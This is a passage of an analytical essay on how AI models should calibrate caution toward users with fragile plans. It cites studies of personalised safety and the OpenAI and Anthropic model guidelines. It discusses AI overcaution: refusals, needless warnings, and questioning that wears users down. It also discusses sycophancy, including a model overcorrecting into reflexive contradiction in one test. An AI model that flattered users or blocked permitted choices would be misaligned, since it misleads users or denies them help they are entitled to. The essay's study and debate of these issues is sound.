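Age is a convenient legal test because it is a single fact that a document can prove. Experience varies by subject, so a company would have to assess the same person separately for shares, medicines and tenancy law. There is also a case for protecting teenagers because of their age, since tolerance for unknown odds seems to peak in the early teens. But an age limit of 18 is a poor way to identify people who can't recognise a bad plan.

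The student who wanted to buy call options with his tuition money is 19. An age predictor might flag him as a minor because he writes like a teenager, and he would probably fail a face check too. He would then show his driving licence, and the assistant would treat him like a professional investor. A 17-year-old who has programmed for years would keep the teen protections even when she asks about code.

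Both new American laws also let companies give everyone the protections designed for minors. Some of these would suit adults badly, such as California's default limit of two hours a day, but a ban on sycophancy would protect novices of any age without age checks. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide was 60, so even with a perfect age check, protections limited to minors would not have covered him.

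## Should assistants grow more cautious when a plan looks fragile?

A ban on sycophancy would stop an assistant from praising a fragile plan, but the assistant would still have to decide how to respond. It could ask a question, raise a doubt or refuse to help. These responses burden users to very different degrees, so the case for more caution depends on the form it takes.

### Six forms of caution

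The table applies six forms of caution to the student who wants to put his $6,000 of tuition money into call options.

| Form of caution | What it could mean for the student | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing facts | The assistant asks when he needs the money and what else he has. | Everyone has to answer, including people whose plans are sound. |
| Naming the assumption that would sink the plan | He loses money unless the share is above $105 when the options expire. | The assistant may pick the wrong assumption. |
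| Proposing a smaller or reversible step | He records the trade on paper and sees how it would have turned out. | Some decisions, such as signing a settlement, have no smaller version. |
| Suggesting a delay | He waits until he has paid his fees. | Waiting can be the danger, as when the time to bring a legal claim is running out. |
| Referring to a professional | He talks to a financial adviser first. | Many people can't reach or afford one. |
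| Refusing | The assistant won't discuss which option to buy. | He learns nothing and can ask another assistant. |

The assistant usually has to ask first, because the answer determines which other response makes sense. If it doesn't know about the student's tuition bill, it has no reason to suggest waiting until he has paid it. Naming the assumption is also more useful than a general warning that options are risky, because it gives the student something specific to check.

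*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a model as safe for a particular user if it recognises when a reply that is harmless to most people would endanger that user, and refuses to give it. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a more gradual system. The system uses the user's profile and request to estimate a risk score from 0 to 100, then allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright.

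Anderson and colleagues propose similar steps for personal advice. The assistant would start with a nudge, move on to a direct challenge, and suggest outside help when the stakes are high. It would also slow down if a user kept asking for reassurance or became more certain on weak evidence.

When a plan looks fragile, an assistant does better to vary its caution by degrees than to choose between helping and refusing. Most such plans are legal, and many would be reasonable for someone else. An assistant that can only comply or refuse will either help a student lose his tuition money or leave him as uninformed as before.

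### Tests of asking and warning

An assistant often needs information about the person to recognise that a plan is fragile. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this information matters. Professionals in health care and finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and money questions that anyone might ask. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first without any information about who had asked and then with a client's profile.

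Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable clients, they scored between 5 and 6. A safety test that doesn't account for the user's circumstances can therefore miss dangers to the most vulnerable users.

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For highly vulnerable clients, this raised the score from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating o3 gave when it didn't know the client. Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their size.

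Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant had about the same effect as adding the facts that users said they were most likely to mention, because the two lists were similar. When both groups ranked 14 facts, their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. Two random sets of five would share about 1.8.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that novices leave out decisive facts. The likely explanation is that the users in Kempermann and colleagues' study had a list in front of them, which reminded them of their debts and dependants. If people recognise the important facts when they see them but don't think of them unprompted, assistants have a good reason to ask about them.

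In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues tested a system that asks users about their circumstances. They first built PENGUIN, a set of 14,000 scenarios on topics such as health, money and relationships. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered with and without a profile of up to ten facts, including the user's age, finances and emotional state. The profile raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, an increase of 43.2%.

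The researchers' questioning system, RAISE, selects the most useful facts to ask for and stops when it has enough. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised scores by up to 31.6%, so a few well-chosen questions may provide much of the benefit of a full profile. But the scores also included empathy and tailoring, so not all of the gain was in safety. The answers to RAISE's questions were already in the profiles, whereas a real person might guess, refuse to answer or leave.

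An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have the decisive fact, but it still has to find it. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) contains about 3,200 requests that sound reasonable until one considers the facts stored about the user. In one, the user wants a seafood restaurant for an outing with a friend who, according to those facts, is allergic to shellfish. Each invented user has about 2,000 stored facts, and on average four of them matter to a given request.

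Ordinary search methods struggled because the relevant facts often didn't resemble the request. For example, a stored note about a tuition deadline shares few words with a question about call options. Kim and colleagues' system did consistently better. It first identifies what might make the request a bad idea, such as a prior commitment, then searches for evidence of it.

PACE also includes requests with no hidden problem, so a model can't do well by objecting to everything. The sleep apnoea test had no such safeguard, because every patient in it needed a referral.

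The closest evidence on naming a doubtful assumption comes from *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), which gave six models yes-or-no debate questions, each with a hint about which answer the user favoured. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some of them moderately but made others worse. The models did much better when shown examples of a fixed series of steps in which they considered what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite.

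Before the steps, when users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to answer "yes" if they leaned towards "yes" as if they leaned towards "no". After the steps, the two rates were almost equal. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist such users, overcorrected and answered "yes" less than half as often when they leaned towards "yes" as when they leaned towards "no". Contradicting users this readily is no better a check on their plans than agreeing with them. The method may also work less well on real plans, because the test used contested questions with one-word answers.

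These tests graded models' replies, so they don't show whether people would make better decisions. The earlier trials of warning banners and withheld advice were less encouraging, but neither addressed what was wrong with a particular decision. A warning that identifies the flaw in someone's plan might work better.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A simple rule is to warn when the expected loss that the warning prevents exceeds its cost:

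p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × d × G

Here p is the chance that the plan fails, q is the chance that a warning stops a plan that would have failed, and L is the loss. On the other side, c is friction, the time and annoyance the warning causes. The last term is the expected value of the good plans the warning deters, where d is the chance that it stops a plan that would have succeeded and G is the gain the user then misses.

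L and G should measure the effect on the person's life, because the same sum matters more to someone who has little. Economists often treat each halving of a person's wealth as equally bad and each doubling as equally good. If the student loses $6,000 of the $6,400 he has in total, he is left with $400, or a sixteenth, so his loss is four halvings.

Suppose a woman with $60,000 in other savings wants to put $6,000 into the same options. The remaining numbers are invented, and the odds are generous. Each investor has a 55% chance of doubling the $6,000 and a 45% chance of losing it all. A warning leads 30% of people to drop the plan, whether or not it would have worked, and its friction does as much harm as 0.001 of a halving.

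| | Student with $400 in other savings | Woman with $60,000 in other savings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the plan fails (L) | 4.000 | 0.138 |
| Gain if it succeeds (G) | 0.954 | 0.126 |
| Expected loss the warning prevents | 0.45 × 0.30 × 4.000 = 0.540 | 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.138 = 0.019 |
| Cost of the warning | 0.001 + 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.954 = 0.158 | 0.001 + 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.126 = 0.022 |
| Should the assistant warn? | Yes | No |

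With these numbers, the assistant should warn the student if the chance of failure is above about 19%, but the woman only if it is above about 49%. To get his case right, the assistant needs to know about his savings, which are the only difference between the two, but it doesn't need a precise estimate of the odds.

A more forceful warning wouldn't change the answer much. If it stops good and bad plans equally often, it prevents more losses but also more gains. A better warning would stop mainly the bad plans. No warning can do that for a pure gamble, but many fragile plans depend on something the user can check. For example, if an assistant tells a dismissed worker that negotiating may not extend the deadline for filing a claim, the worker can look up the rule and keep negotiating if the deadline is still far off.

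Sometimes the assistant can't tell which kind of user it has. In this example, warning everyone is worthwhile if more than about one in 120 people who ask is in the student's position, because the warning helps him far more than it inconveniences each person like the woman. That supports a brief standard warning about dangerous products. But people who see too many needless warnings may stop reading them, including the important ones.

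The measure of loss is crude because it ignores the student's future earnings, which would make the loss less serious, and the possibility that he has to leave university, which would make it more serious. The rule also depends on an honest estimate of p. If a sycophantic assistant adopts the student's optimism and puts the chance of failure at 10%, the same calculation would lead it to keep quiet.

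### Informing a choice without overriding it

Taken literally, the rule implies that the assistant should stop the student altogether. If a refusal were certain to stop him, it would prevent an expected loss of 1.8 halvings while causing a loss of about 0.5, a much larger net benefit than the warning provides. In practice, he could use another assistant. The rule also gives no weight to his right to decide for himself. The debate about paternalism is largely about how much weight that right deserves.

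Soft paternalism means intervening only to make sure a choice is informed and voluntary, and then respecting it. John Stuart Mill gave a classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn them and let them choose. He made exceptions for children and people too excited to think properly.

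On this view, the assistant should find out whether the student understands that he could lose everything before his fees are due. If he does, the decision is his. Novices have the same right to decide as experts, but they are more likely to be missing something important, so an assistant has more reason to speak up with them. Mill's exception for people too excited to think clearly also fits the dual-systems account of teenage risk-taking, in which a strong attraction to reward can overwhelm good reasoning.

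People who put more weight on adult autonomy may object that the student asked about options, not about how to run his life. An assistant could always claim that a user isn't informed enough yet and keep asking questions, so a duty to inform could end up wearing people down. Anderson and colleagues also note that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and put people off using the assistant.

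These are good reasons to limit how an assistant intervenes, but they don't justify silence. If the assistant compares brokers and ignores the tuition money, it still makes the plan easier to carry out. It can raise the problem once, explain it briefly and accept the student's answer. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to justify pushback with the user's own goals or the evidence, and to let the user overrule it. The student wants to stay at university, so pointing out that he may not be able to pay his fees doesn't impose someone else's values on him.

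Respecting a decision is also different from agreeing with it. If the student says he understands the risk and wants to go ahead, the assistant can explain how to place the order while still warning that he could lose his tuition money. Many of the models in the pushback tests failed to make this distinction.

Anderson and colleagues would let users decide much of this. Companies would offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being. People could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Adults who dislike unsolicited advice could then avoid most of it.

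The weakness of this proposal is that novices may not choose the mode they need, since someone who doesn't know that a plan is bad has little reason to ask for a coach. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the default setting and the names of the modes would still influence people, and they want companies to audit those choices. A company could also have its assistant point out potentially ruinous assumptions in every mode and let users control how much other criticism they get.

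### Treating users equally

An assistant that becomes more cautious when a user seems young or poorly educated may give that person worse advice. It might recommend safer investments than they need, or refer them to a professional for a question it would answer for someone else. Small cues can have such effects, as when Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a woman" to a prompt. Poor spelling might similarly affect the advice given to someone writing in a second language, who would have no way of knowing that it had.

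An assistant's caution should depend on facts relevant to the plan. The student's deadline and his $400 in other savings affect whether he can bear the loss, but his spelling doesn't. An assistant can ask everyone the same questions and apply the same rule to the answers, much as suitability rules require of human advisers. The advice will differ because people's circumstances do. Giving everyone the same advice wouldn't be fair either, since Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answer could be safe for one client and unsafe for another.

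An auditor could test whether an assistant is fair by giving it the same plan from someone with $400 in other savings and someone with $60,000, each written in both fluent and clumsy English. A fair assistant would be more cautious with the person who has $400, and the quality of the English would not affect its caution.

Even a fair assistant would warn poorer people more often, because the rule tells it to warn the student about many plans that the woman could pursue without a warning. Any one warning may be right, but people with little money sometimes have to take risks to improve their lives, such as moving to another city for work or starting a small business. An assistant that repeatedly discouraged such plans could help keep them poor.

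Proposing a smaller step partly answers this objection. At the same generous odds, a $200 bet would leave the student slightly better off on average by the measure used above, while the $6,000 bet would leave him much worse off. The smaller bet would also give him experience, and if he lost, he could still pay his fees and keep his place at university. This doesn't help with decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to move. For those, the assistant can only explain the risks and how to reverse the decision.

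### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the human agency value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

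The approach in OpenAI's Model Spec is close to soft paternalism. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rejects both a model that seeks immediate approval and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model should consider how users might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think. For example, it can mention that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

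Several of the six forms of caution appear in the Spec. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should ask or state what it is assuming. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user first when a payee's bank details have changed.

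Two other provisions are relevant to sycophancy and equal treatment. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it. According to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. An assistant that quietly gave worse investment advice to people who spell badly would violate that principle.

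OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Asking about changed bank details is easy to defend, because almost every user would want the assistant to do it. The harder case is a student who understands the danger, has heard the warning and still wants help. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked considerations "when appropriate", but that phrase doesn't specify how likely or serious a loss must be before the model should raise it.

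OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on users being wise. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The same worry applies to personal advice. An overly cautious human adviser affects a few hundred clients, but a mistaken rule in a popular assistant could discourage millions of people from the same sound plan. An overly permissive rule would spread just as widely, so the argument supports caution about any rule, not only protective ones.

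OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets out separate principles for users under 18. Models should talk to teenagers without condescending to them or treating them as adults, and should take extra care over self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, graphic content, dangerous activities and substances, eating disorders and body image, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The list doesn't include money or legal disputes, so the 16-year-old who wants to put all her savings into a new cryptocurrency would depend mainly on the general rules about overlooked consequences.

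Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being and avoid sycophancy, but it counts needless caveats and lectures as failures. If a user shows signs of being a minor, Claude should adjust its answers, but it shouldn't assume someone's age from inconclusive evidence.

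OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ mainly in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, since anyone can test whether an agent asks before paying a bill to a new account. A model with good judgement might do better where no rule applies, as with a teenager's savings, but its developer has fewer rules to cite when a user asks why it questioned one plan and not another.
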